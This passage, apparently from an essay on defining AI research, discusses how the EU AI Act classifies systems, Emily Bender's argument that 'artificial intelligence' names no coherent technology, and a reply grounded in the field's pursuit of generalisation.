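The Act classifies systems rather than research, so it doesn't decide whether the ridge regression paper is AI research. The Commission wants each system judged on its own architecture and functions, with no automatic lists. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. If a company later built the estimator into software for assessing benefit claims, the regulator would examine the software, and the theorem's origin in a statistics department would make no difference. Even among systems that count as AI, the Commission says the vast majority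 face no requirements under the Act, because the duties depend mainly on how much harm a system could do.

### Bender's argument that "AI" never named one thing

These disagreements could mean that the category itself is flawed. The linguist Emily Bender holds that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies "and it never has". People apply the name to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products, match faces and generate text. She argues that grouping them is part of the sales pitch, because a single system that did all of this would look like a flexible learner, when in fact each task has a separate system built for it. Attempts at a general definition fall back on human intelligence, which she also considers ill-defined.

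The argument explains much of the confusion in the catalogues and the law. The Commission had to cover both hand-written expert systems and networks trained on data with one definition, and it excluded a chess program while including other kinds of search. Bender's remedy of naming the technology under discussion would improve many counts of AI papers, because two people could check whether a paper uses neural networks and agree on the answer.

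However, her factual premise has weakened. Protein prediction still relies on specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, write software, answer questions about pictures and prove theorems. The term "AI" still covers more than one technology, but the impression of a flexible learner no longer comes only from the shared name.

The best reply to Bender, which does not depend on recent progress, is that a research field can be coherent without a coherent set of technologies. Medicine includes vaccines, scalpels and talking therapies, which have almost nothing in common as techniques, but people know roughly what medical research is because they know what it is for. Bender herself accepts that AI names a research field, with its own conferences and journals, and that one can understand it as a search for methods that generalise across tasks.

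She distinguishes three senses of "generalise". A system can work on data that its developers did not use to build it, one kind of algorithm can learn from many kinds of data, or a machine could learn as flexibly as a person. She regards this last ambition as far more problematic than the other two. Statisticians and learning theorists have studied the first sense, as error on new cases, since the 1960s. A ridge regression estimator that works on both hospital records and satellite images arguably generalises in the second sense, if modestly. If generalisation is what unites the field, a theorem about prediction error is much more central to it than the catalogues suggest.
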